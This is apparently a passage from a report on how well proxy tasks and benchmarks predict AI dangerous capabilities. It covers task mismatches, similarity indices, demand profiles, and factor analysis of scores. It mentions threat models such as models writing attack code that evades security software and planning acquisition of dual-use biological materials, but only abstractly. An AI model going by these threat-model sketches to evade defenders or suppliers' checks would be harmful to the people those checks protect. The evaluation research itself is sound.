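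Tests of separate steps can therefore overstate how well a model working alone would do on the whole task. But a whole-task score may understate what a model can contribute when it works with a competent person. The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the subtasks one at a time, within a single conversation, than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves. An attacker who knows how to divide up the job could do the same.

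The size of the gap in these experiments may be weak evidence about current systems. The models date from early 2025 or before, the tasks involved at most five blocks, and the researchers left out runs that the model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. The gap could also run in the opposite direction, because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a longer task might give a model time to notice a mistake in one part while working on another.

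### Duration

A task can have few steps and still take weeks. METR wants tasks that would take a human professional at least six hours, and some that would take more than 20, but short tests are cheaper and more common. They usually overstate the danger because the model has less to keep track of and fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work without a fatal error, and these errors are independent. It would complete a 40-hour project only about 13% of the time (0.95^40). If it can notice and repair its mistakes, the figure could be much higher, so recovering from errors matters more in a long attack than in a short test.

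Evaluators can lengthen a test by stringing small tasks together. METR is unenthusiastic about chains with contrived links, such as a puzzle that yields the password to the next puzzle's instructions. A system could solve such a chain without planning a project or remembering why it made an earlier decision, so the test could overstate the danger. A test that stops a model after a few hours, on the other hand, understates the danger from an attacker who would let it run for a month.

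### Knowledge and tools

The same hacking puzzle can measure different abilities depending on the model's training data and internet access. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an evaluator who tests whether a model can discover new software flaws by giving it a program with a hidden flaw. The model may reproduce the solution from memory if the puzzle was in its training data, or find a description of the flaw if it can search the web. In either case, the test overstates its ability to discover flaws. Cutting off internet access prevents the search, but real attackers are usually online, so the test may then understate what they could do with the model.

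METR would address memorisation by making tasks novel, for example by replacing a Python interpreter task with one for an obscure new programming language. This is sensible for measuring problem-solving, but it also removes knowledge that the model could legitimately use in the real task. A remembered method is as useful to an attacker as an invented one, so making a test novel brings it closer to the harmful task only if that task is also novel.

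Using harmless subject matter in a test raises a similar difficulty. If a developer has removed texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data, the model may know much more about a common laboratory virus than about the one in the threat model. A test with the laboratory virus would then overstate the danger, even if it copied the procedure faithfully.

Evaluators also decide how much of the situation to describe. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares written scenarios with the working conditions of an AI agent, a model connected to tools that let it act. The paper is about how models tend to behave rather than what they can do, but the contrast matters for capability tests too. In its example, the written scenario states that an email announces the model's replacement, while an agent would have to find that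 email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and file listings. A test that supplies the relevant facts is easier because the model doesn't have to find them. However, the test may also restrict the model's outputs more than the real task would. For example, a model choosing between printed answers cannot write a program to check them.

METR would like tasks without artificial restrictions, because a real agent could browse the web and run code. But it also wants every run to be identical and, ideally, the agent's actions to have no effects outside the test. It therefore suggests using local copies of websites and documentation. These copies leave out whatever an attacker would have found elsewhere, and they don't change or fail as live services do.

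### Opponents and scoring

A cyberattack test can resemble a real attack by including defenders. Gekker and colleagues consider malicious code that most basic security products would catch before it did any harm. A model that writes such code could do well in an undefended test and still pose little threat to a monitored network. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest defining the dangerous ability to include evasion, so that the model must move between machines inside a network with a high probability of escaping standard security software. Leaving defenders out overstates the danger, but making them more alert than any real organisation could manage would understate it.

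A test also gives information that an attacker would lack. A contestant in a hacking competition knows that somebody has already found a flaw in the program, and knows the attack has worked when the hidden text appears. Someone probing a real program may be looking for a flaw that does not exist, and someone growing a virus may wait days to learn that an early step went wrong. Clear and rapid feedback therefore tends to make a test easier than the real task.

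Scoring can overstate or understate a model's ability. METR gives the example of a difficult forensic investigation that ends in a yes-or-no answer, which a model could guess correctly half the time. METR would rather have the model recover a random ten-character string. Strict automatic scoring can also fail a model that did the work but made a small formatting error, and an all-or-nothing score doesn't show how close the model came. These problems lie more in the measurement than in the task, so a more realistic setting would not fix them.

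### Physical skill and the human user

A written test of laboratory knowledge doesn't measure manual skill. A model may describe exactly how to keep cells alive, and a beginner following the description may still contaminate the dish. For a threat model that depends on bench work, a written test overstates the danger to the extent that the difficulty lies in technique. But a text-only test can also miss other help a model could give, such as identifying the mistake from a photograph of the dish. The laboratory trial of novices included both the advice and the physical work.

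The person using the model matters even when all the work takes place on a computer. Evaluators often have a model work alone, which understates the danger if an attacker would do the steps the model fails at. Gekker and colleagues describe a threat model in which software developers attack the infrastructure company that employs them. These attackers already know the network and how to program, so a model may fail a test that requires those skills even though it has everything the attackers lack.

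A test can also overstate how much a model would help the novice in the threat model if an expert does the prompting, even when the prompts and the task are realistic. An experienced evaluator knows what to ask, recognises a wrong answer and tries again, while a novice may accept the wrong answer and lose a week.

Most tests contain several of these mismatches at once. In a typical hacking puzzle, the model is told that a flaw exists and faces no defenders, which makes the puzzle easier than a real attack. The model may also have no internet access or human help, which makes it harder. Listing these differences doesn't show whether the puzzle overstates or understates the overall danger, because that depends on how much each one changes the chance of success.

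## Measuring closeness by describing the tasks

Some researchers have tried to measure the distance between tasks, such as a hacking puzzle and a real attack, because a list of their differences doesn't show how far apart they are. An evaluator chooses features, such as how much chemistry a task requires and how long it takes, and rates every task on each of them. Each task is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the evaluator can compute the distance between any two points.

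This method is attractive because nobody has to carry out the harmful task. An expert can judge how much chemistry a weapon requires without making one. But as Goodman pointed out, somebody has to choose the features and decide how much each one counts. A bad choice produces a precise number that is unrelated to whether success on one task predicts success on the other.

### An index with 18 features

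Vaccaro and colleagues, who proposed the uplift ratio, also outline a similarity index for proxy tasks. They build on Task Space, an approach from research on teams, where studies had used such different tasks that their results were hard to compare. *Tasks Beyond Taxonomies* (2023), by Xinlan Emily Hu, Abdullah Almaatouq and others, proposed a shared multidimensional space for team tasks. Almaatouq also co-wrote the uplift paper. Vaccaro and colleagues want a similar space for harmful tasks and their proxies, and would publish the ratings so that other researchers could add new proxies to the same space.

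The worked example comes from biosecurity. The proxy task is to design a protocol for making a benign protein from mail-order materials. The target task is to write a plan for acquiring dual-use biological materials, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. Each task gets 18 ratings in four groups.

| Group | Features | Proxy ratings | Target ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | complexity, expertise, reasoning type, time horizon | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 |
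| Domain knowledge | programming, chemistry, biology, physics, social engineering, materials | 0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 |
| Resources | tools, breadth of information, coordination, materials | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Risk | detectability, reversibility, potential scale, immediacy | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 |

Some of these are easier to interpret than others. A rating of 0.8 for "reasoning type" is unclear, because that sounds like a category rather than an amount.

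The similarity of the proxy *p* to the target *t* is

S(*p*, *t*) = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ*t*ₖ / (|Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ| × |Σ *w*ₖ*t*ₖ|),

where *p*ₖ and *t*ₖ are the two tasks' ratings on feature *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that feature in the field concerned. Vaccaro and colleagues report a similarity of 0.78 for their example.

The index is useful only if similar tasks also give similar results, so the proposal includes a validation protocol. Researchers would collect many pairs of proxy and target tasks, measure uplift on both tasks in each pair, and compute each pair's similarity. They would then check that uplift on the proxies correlates with uplift on the targets, with a recommended minimum correlation of 0.25. Finally, they would fit a logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

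P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S)).

P(valid) is the probability that a pair with similarity S reaches the minimum correlation. With β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 0.88, so Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that the proxy would probably pass.

They call this an example framework and say that experts and experiments should determine the features and weights. The two β values are also assumptions chosen for illustration, so the 0.88 is not evidence for a proxy task. Still, few proposals for measuring closeness are this explicit, and the example is worth working through because other attempts could easily have the same problems.

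### Recomputing the example

The paper refers to a set of biosecurity weights but never gives them, so nobody can reproduce the 0.78. It does include the ratings, so readers can easily try other weights. Equal weights that add up to one give a similarity of 1.08, while setting every weight to one gives 0.06.

In both cases all the features count equally, so the two answers should agree. They differ because the weights appear once in the top of the fraction and twice in the bottom. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the top ten times larger and the bottom a hundred times larger, so the similarity falls to a tenth. An evaluator can get any positive score by rescaling the weights this way, and equal weights of about 0.077, for example, give 0.78.

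Requiring the weights to add up to one would fix the units, but no single value of the index would indicate identical tasks. With equal weights, the proxy's similarity to itself is 1.22 and the target's similarity to itself is 1.18. A task with the same non-zero rating on every feature would also have a similarity of exactly 1 to every other task. The paper gives the formula twice in the same form, so a typo in one place doesn't explain these problems.

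Vaccaro and colleagues may have had in mind something like *cosine similarity*, a standard measure based on the angle between two lists of numbers:

cos(*p*, *t*) = Σ *p*ₖ*t*ₖ / (√Σ *p*ₖ² × √Σ *t*ₖ²).

When no rating is negative, the cosine lies between 0 and 1, and a task compared with itself gets 1. The example's cosine is 0.90. A weighted version would give 0.78 if each of the four risk features counted nearly five times as much as each of the others.

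The cosine has its own weakness because it ignores the overall level of the ratings. If a proxy requires half as much of everything as the target does, the cosine is still 1. Evaluators need to know about this difference, because success on an easy version of a task is poor evidence of success on the hard one. Straight-line distance would reflect the difference, but it wouldn't show whether the proxy was easier or harder than the target.

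### Whether harmfulness should count

Almost all the measured difference between the two tasks comes from the risk features. The cosine similarity is 0.90 with all features included, 0.99 without the risk features, and 0.65 on the risk features alone.

A safe proxy is supposed to differ from its target in these respects, so a proxy scores lower on an index that includes them because it is safe, even if the proxy requires the same skills as the target. If the question is whether a model can design a protocol, it shouldn't matter how many people the product could hurt.

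Some risk features do also change the work. An attacker who wants to avoid detection may have to buy materials without alarming the suppliers, and a large quantity is usually harder to make than a small one. It would be better to rate this extra work directly, for example as "skill needed to get past suppliers' checks". From a low rating, the evaluator would learn that the proxy leaves out part of the work, which simulated suppliers might add. A low rating for "potential scale" doesn't separate missing work from the fact that the proxy is harmless.

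The 0.99 is also a little worrying, because designing a laboratory protocol and planning a series of purchases are different jobs, yet their ratings differ by at most 0.2 on each of the 14 remaining features. The acquisition plan is rated lower for social engineering (manipulating people) than the protein protocol, although obtaining restricted materials might well involve deceiving somebody. With features as broad as "complexity" and "biology", many pairs of biology tasks would look nearly identical.

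### From similarity to validity

The illustrative curve gives two tasks with nothing in common (a similarity of zero) a 0.68 probability of forming a valid pair. Raising the similarity to 1 increases that probability only to 0.91. The assumed curve therefore hardly distinguishes good proxies from bad ones, though real data could produce a steeper curve.

The standard for a valid proxy also differs between the main text and the appendix. The main text requires an *R²* above 0.25 on data that the researchers didn't use to fit the prediction. R² is the share of the variation in target results that a prediction from proxy results accounts for. The appendix sets the threshold at a correlation of 0.25, which in a simple linear prediction is an R² of about 0.06. An R² of 0.25 would require a correlation of at least 0.5. A proxy could therefore meet the weaker standard while leaving 94% of the variation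 in target results unexplained.

A correlation across all the pairs doesn't validate any single pair, either. If researchers tested 20 pairs, uplift on the proxies could correlate strongly with uplift on the targets even if one pair had an uplift of 1.1 on the proxy and 6 on the target. To validate a particular pair, researchers would have to measure uplift on both tasks repeatedly, with different models or different groups of people, and compute a correlation for that pair alone. Each measurement is a full experiment with human participants. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't be enough if uplift on the target was always three times as high, unless the researchers knew the multiplier and corrected for it.

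Nobody is allowed to measure uplift on the worst target tasks, so the pairs would have to consist of tasks that are safe to run. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first showing that a proxy predicts performance on similar but distinct tasks, and only then extending the findings to dissimilar ones. This is sensible, but the second step assumes that the link between similarity and validity is the same for harmful tasks as for harmless ones. If weapons work depends on some feature that was missing from the harmless pairs, such as working in secret, the curve would not show its effect.

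Publishing the shared map also carries risks. For a dangerous biological procedure, a public list of the harmless exercises that most resemble each step could serve as a training syllabus. Restricting access would reduce the danger, but fewer researchers could then check the ratings.

Vaccaro and colleagues mention several possible extensions. One would add a language model's comparison of the tasks' written descriptions. This might catch features that the experts forgot, but it might also reward similar wording, which a proxy need not share with its target. For example, the description of METR's exercise in making a model talk about mathematics doesn't resemble a description of a crime. Another extension would learn the weights from data, although the quantity that the printed formula maximises doesn't depend on the weights. A third would compare sets of tasks by averaging the similarity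 of every proxy to every target. This average could mislead when each proxy covers a different part of the job. If each of three proxies perfectly matched a different one of three target steps and had nothing in common with the other two, the set would cover the whole job, but its average similarity would be only one third.

### Rating what a task demands

A *demand profile* is a list of ratings of how much of each ability or kind of knowledge a task requires. It doesn't cover how harmful the task is. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed the most thoroughly tested method for making these profiles, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* has since published the study, according to *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the study. The numbers here are from the 2025 preprint.

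ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 (the task doesn't require this at all) to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The last two cover other sources of difficulty. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the task is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, which affects how likely a model is to have memorised it. *Volume* rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. It is scored separately from mathematical ability because ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, even though they require no better arithmetic. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

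Each scale has a written rubric that defines the ability, describes each level and gives three example tasks per level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for it, the solver has to understand that she still believes it is in the basket. The puzzle might be rated level 4 for reasoning about other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

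Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Paying people to do this would have been very expensive. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 across the scales, where 1 would be perfect. As Zhou and colleagues say, the human ratings are not a gold standard, because nobody has an independent record of a question's true level.

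The profiles show that some benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest. One set of civil service exam questions, presented as a test of logical reasoning, also requires a good deal of most other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time contain hardly any difficult questions. An evaluator using such a test as a proxy could learn from its profile that a low score might come from a lack of knowledge, or that a high score might mean very little.

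### Estimating what a model can do

ADeLe rates models on the same scales as tasks. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by their level on that scale. At each level, they drop any question rated higher on some other scale, because the model might fail it for an unrelated reason. They then plot the model's success rate against the level and fit a falling logistic curve. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%.

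This method gives Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science. The model answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test had contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, the model's score would have dropped below 40%, but its estimated ability would still have been 4.3. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, this estimate mostly doesn't depend on the test's mix of easy and hard questions.

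The evaluator can then compare a model's abilities directly with a task's demands. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict that the model will fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the task demands 4.

For their predictions, they used a more flexible method. For each of 15 models, they trained a *random forest*, a standard statistical technique that combines many decision trees, to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared this with two methods that used the text of the question, one based on a numerical summary of the words and the other a Llama model trained for the purpose.

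They used AUROC to measure how well each method separated successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that the method gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Trained Llama model |
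|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On familiar tasks the ratings did no better than the trained Llama model, but training took four seconds on a laptop processor for each model studied, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama method. On unfamiliar tasks the ratings did better. Their probabilities were also more accurate, with an average gap of about 2 percentage points between predicted and observed success rates, compared with 7.5 for the Llama method.

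Zhou and colleagues then held back entire benchmarks. The AUROC for the demand ratings fell to 0.75, with a typical gap of 4 points, and the other two methods got much worse. This is the most encouraging result for measuring closeness by description. It suggests that rated demands capture something about difficulty that carries over from one test to another, and that they do this better than the wording of a question does.

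It also falls far short of what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs. With an AUROC of 0.75, the method ranks a failure above a success about a quarter of the time. Performance fell most for the reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to gaps in their collection of questions, including a shortage of extremely difficult ones. The harmful tasks worth worrying about are probably extremely difficult too. The unfamiliar benchmarks were still sets of written questions, so they were far more like the familiar ones than a month-long intrusion into a company's network would be.

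*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 ratings like these as coordinates to measure the distance between questions, then grouped nearby questions and tested models on one from each group. It predicted the models' full scores on a well-known collection of benchmarks from 0.25% of the questions, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. So questions with similar demands seem to stand in for each other fairly well. But the chosen questions came from the same benchmarks as the ones they represented, and errors on single questions can cancel out in an overall score.

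### Reading a proxy through its demand profile

Demand profiles keep the information about level that a cosine loses, so they can help an evaluator decide what to use a proxy for. Suppose a harmful task demands level 4 in natural science, 3 in critical thinking and 5 in volume, while a quiz demands 4, 2 and 1. The quiz is no more demanding than the harmful task on any scale, so failing it can help rule out the dangerous ability, provided that the scales cover everything that matters. To show that a model has the ability, the evaluator would need a proxy that demands at least as much as the harmful task on every scale.

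Many proxies will be harder than the target on some scales and easier on others. The evaluator then has to estimate the model's abilities and use them to predict how it would do on the target. She needs to know how abilities combine to do this, because strength in one sometimes makes up for weakness in another, and sometimes a single weakness is enough to make the model fail.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, treat these as two ends of one range. For each ability a task requires, they compute a margin *m*ₖ, which is the model's ability minus the demand on a common scale. They combine the margins of the *K* abilities into

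z = α − (1/τ) log[(1/*K*) Σ e^(−τ*m*ₖ)],

and a logistic curve converts z into a probability of success. The constant α sets the general level. When τ is close to zero, z depends on the average margin, so strengths offset weaknesses. When τ is very large, only the worst margin matters.

The choice can make a large difference. For a model with a margin of +2 on one ability and −2 on another, and with α set to zero, the chance of success is 50% if the margins are averaged and 12% if only the lowest one counts. With τ = 1, the value Prunty and colleagues use, it is 21%. Much laboratory work is probably closer to the weakest-link case, since skill in chemistry can't save a contaminated cell culture. But an attacker with bench experience could supply the ability the model lacks, and then the model's weakest ability would matter much less. Prunty and colleagues chose their value by testing how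 well they could recover the abilities of simulated agents. They leave the question of whether real tasks behave this way to future work.

### Demand profiles at work

Prunty and colleagues wanted to help companies decide which jobs to give to AI systems. Like the evaluator, they had benchmark results and wanted to draw conclusions about work that no benchmark contains. They wrote their own list of 18 abilities and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate about 19,500 benchmark questions against it. They used these ratings to estimate the profiles of six AI systems.

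The two raters' scores were almost unrelated on two of the abilities, one of which was remembering to do something later, and Prunty and colleagues dropped both. On the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Many of the demands also rose and fell together, because hard questions tend to require several abilities at once, so Prunty and colleagues merged the 16 into eight. Such overlap is a problem for any index that adds up features, because if "expertise" and "biology" go up together, a simple sum counts the same difference twice.

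The researchers asked employees which abilities mattered in their work. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, picked five abilities for each activity and divided 100 points among them. The analysis used answers from 410 people in six fields, from warehouses to programming. The researchers would have preferred to rate the workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the benchmark questions, but they judged this rarely feasible because employees couldn't rate every instance of their work and few roles come with a ready-made set of written tasks.

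This gives the *importance* of each ability, which differs from the level of it that a task demands. Reading may be the most important ability for a simple clerical task that requires only a low level of it. The resulting scores can rank AI systems by how well they suit an activity, but they don't give the probability that a system will succeed. Applying the shortcut to an attack would show which abilities attackers consider important, but not whether a model has enough of them.

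Most activities needed much the same abilities, chiefly planning, memory and language. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and the order of the others changed little from one activity to the next. This similarity makes it harder to measure closeness with general abilities. If selling, coding and repairing machines have similar profiles, a proxy may look close to its target only because most work needs the same abilities. The survey may exaggerate the similarity, since it limited people to five abilities per activity. Finer scales or the inclusion of specialist knowledge might separate the activities better.

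Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits for long jobs that involve tools. Their benchmarks consist mostly of text and contain too little long-term planning, interactive tool use and image interpretation, which they think are among the areas where current systems are weakest and differ most. No question reached level 5 on any of the eight merged abilities. They also tested models on their own, whereas companies increasingly use models with added memory, planning software and other tools. These additions can compensate for a model's weaknesses. For example, if a program keeps track of what has changed in the background, the model doesn't have to. A profile of the model alone could therefore understate the dangerous capabilities an attacker could get from it with good software.

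The rubrics also describe what a task demands of a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, for which people rely heavily on planning, while an AI system may often succeed by matching patterns it has seen before. They say the framework can't show on its own where human-based ratings mislead, so researchers will have to compare its predictions with what happens when people use the systems.

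### Which features to add

Ability isn't the only thing that determines success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend rated demands to *propensities*, which are tendencies such as seeking or avoiding risk. More ability is never a handicap in the usual models, but a system can easily be too cautious or too reckless for a task. They therefore rate each task with a lower limit *b*₁ and an upper limit *b*₂, and model the chance of success as

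P = A × σ(*a*(θ − *b*₁)) × σ(*a*(*b*₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the system's tendency, σ is the logistic curve, *a* sets how sharply success drops outside the limits, and A scales the result so that the chance of success reaches 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted models' behaviour better from abilities and propensities together than from either alone.

This could matter for proxy tasks in computer security. An undefended puzzle has a wide band, because a model can try one noisy attack after another without penalty. On a monitored network, the same behaviour might get the model caught within minutes. The puzzle and the real attack could therefore require the same technical skills but favour different models.

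Other evaluators describe a task by a single feature, usually the time a skilled person would need. Hours are easy to understand, and evaluators can often estimate them before any AI system has done the task. But a model will probably do better on a two-hour task with clear instructions and an automatic check than on a two-hour task in which it must first find out what the client wants. Tests contain more tasks of the first kind because they are easier to write and score, so a measure based on time alone is likely to overstate what models can do.

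A *portfolio* of features is a compromise. For each task, the evaluator might record the time it takes, the cost of the labour, how clearly the goal is specified, and how much a person had to contribute when doing it with a model. Every added feature requires more data to calibrate and makes the result harder to interpret, since a point in eight dimensions is much harder to picture than a 40-hour job. To keep the list short, the evaluator can start with a few features and look for tasks where predictions based on them fail badly. Whatever those tasks have in common is a good candidate for the next feature. This method requires results from models that have attempted the tasks.

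## Measuring closeness by comparing performance

Evaluators can measure closeness by comparing results instead of listing features. Two tasks are then close if the systems that do well on one also do well on the other, whatever the tasks look like. For example, a crossword and a network intrusion would be close if models' scores on them were strongly correlated. But the evaluator needs scores on both tasks and has to decide which models to compare, and that decision can matter as much as the choice of features.

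### From a table of scores to a measure

The comparison uses a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each task. The simplest measure of closeness between two tasks is the correlation between their columns, which is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

A table with 20 columns has 190 correlations between pairs of columns, so researchers usually summarise them with *factor analysis*, which separates the variation that tasks share from the variation specific to each task. Psychologists developed this method for human test results, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how to apply it to AI, with models replacing people and tasks replacing test questions. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence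 explained this. The same pattern in models' scores would suggest a single general factor.

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If *K* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with each other, this sum accounts for a share of

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

For five tests, a "general factor" accounts for 20% of the variation when the tests are unrelated and 60% when the correlation between them, *r*, is only 0.5. A figure of 60% is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

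*Regression* predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on the others. This is closer to what an evaluator wants than correlation is, because two tasks can correlate perfectly even if every model passes one and fails the other. But to fit a regression, the evaluator needs some models' scores on the target task.

### What one general factor explains

Language models' benchmark scores correlate strongly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Across eight of the benchmarks, every pair correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks (general knowledge, arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science), one component accounted for 90% of the variation,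 compared with the usual 40–60% in human testing.

Larger samples give somewhat lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that the general factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to three factors stronger than random data would produce. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found 66%. The methods differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

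Even when a general factor explains 75% of the variation in models' scores on a task, predictions based on it can be far off. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing the average score for every model will typically be wrong by about 20 points. Someone who knows a model's general ability exactly will still typically be wrong by about 10, because the error is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. If a developer has to add safeguards at a score of 50, a prediction of 45 is not much help in deciding whether the model needs them.

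After Krakauer removed the general component, some of what remained was specific to particular kinds of task. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and arithmetic with coding (0.53). Seven of the ten pairs had negative correlations, which Krakauer takes as a sign that general ability hides specialised abilities. However, the method itself produces much of this negative correlation. Subtracting a model's overall level from its five scores leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, so the average correlation between them has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer's is −0.24. Only the pairs far from that figure are informative, such as the two positive ones and the −0.80 between arithmetic and graduate-level science.

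*DEPART* (2026), an analysis of models' scores in many languages, gives the general factor a much smaller role in reasoning. On language-understanding tests, which model was tested accounted for two-thirds of the variation in scores. On reasoning tests, a model's overall level typically moved its score by about 6 points, while its strengths and weaknesses on each benchmark moved it by about 12, so its average on several reasoning tests would be a poor guide to its score on another.

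*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a *bifactor* model that would measure this directly. The model attributes variation on each question to a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark, and assumes that the two are unrelated. An evaluator could then see how much a hacking benchmark measures beyond general ability. The paper acknowledges that real abilities are unlikely to divide so neatly.

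A test with a single score may also measure more than one thing. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 models' responses to 398 items in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They found that several dimensions predicted the responses better than one did. HarmBench measures whether models refuse, so this result is not direct evidence about ability. But if a score combines several dimensions, an evaluator who uses it as one column in the table will be correlating a mixture of them.

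### Progress from one generation to the next

The main flaw in this approach is that newer models tend to be better at everything. In the invented table below, four developers each release one model in each of three successive generations. Each cell shows the model's hacking score, followed by its biology score.

| Developer | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 40, 40 | 70, 70 |
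| B | 10, 20 | 40, 50 | 70, 80 |
| C | 20, 10 | 50, 40 | 80, 70 |
| D | 20, 20 | 50, 50 | 80, 80 |

Within each generation, the correlation between hacking and biology scores is exactly zero, so a model that scores higher on hacking is no more likely to score higher on biology. Across all 12 models, however, the correlation is 0.96, and one component accounts for 98% of the variation. This correlation arises only because developers improved both abilities between generations.

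Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If developers keep improving hacking and biology abilities together, hacking scores will give a good idea of how much better the next generation will be at biology. They won't help to choose the safer of two models released in the same month. If a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data, hacking scores will keep rising while biology scores stay the same, and an evaluator using hacking as a proxy would wrongly conclude that the precaution had failed.

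Real scores are less extreme than the invented ones. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each of the five core benchmarks. With that trend removed, the general component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71. Release date therefore explains some of the general component, but far from all of it.

A richer developer's model may also beat a poorer developer's model from the same month at everything simply because it is larger. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for model size, measured by number of parameters.

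Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size. In a standard analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In Kearns's preferred model, two factors accounted for 41% and 36%. That model includes size, but it also replaces the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. A version with the curve but without size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The extent to which ability looks general therefore depends partly on the assumed relationship between ability and score.

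It is also unclear how much of the trend a researcher should remove. If larger and newer models have more of some general ability, controlling for size or date removes part of that ability along with the confound. Comparing models within a single period avoids this problem but leaves few models. Krakauer's general component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. This decline may mean that models are becoming more specialised, but four models are very few, and recent models also score close together near the top of older benchmarks, which can weaken the correlations by itself.

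### PACE: predicting agent scores from cheap questions

Testing AI agents is expensive. SWE-bench Verified, which has an agent repair 500 real software problems, costs roughly $600 to run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while most ordinary benchmark questions cost less than a cent each. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict scores on four agent benchmarks from 100 cheap questions, chosen from about 60,000 across 19 benchmarks.

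Song and colleagues first compute, for each question, the rank correlation between the models' scores on it and their scores on the agent benchmark. They ignore the sign, so a question that better agents tend to get wrong is as eligible as one they tend to get right. They make one list of the questions with the strongest correlations, and a second that also favours questions that reflect the main patterns in the whole table of scores. They then fit a regression to each list and combine the two predictions.

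To check the method, they leave out one of their 14 models, choose the questions and fit the regressions with the other 13, and predict the missing model's score. They repeat this for every model.

| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | answers questions using the web and other tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
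| SWE-bench Verified | repairs software | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | repairs software, with images in the reports | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | writes tests that expose faults | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

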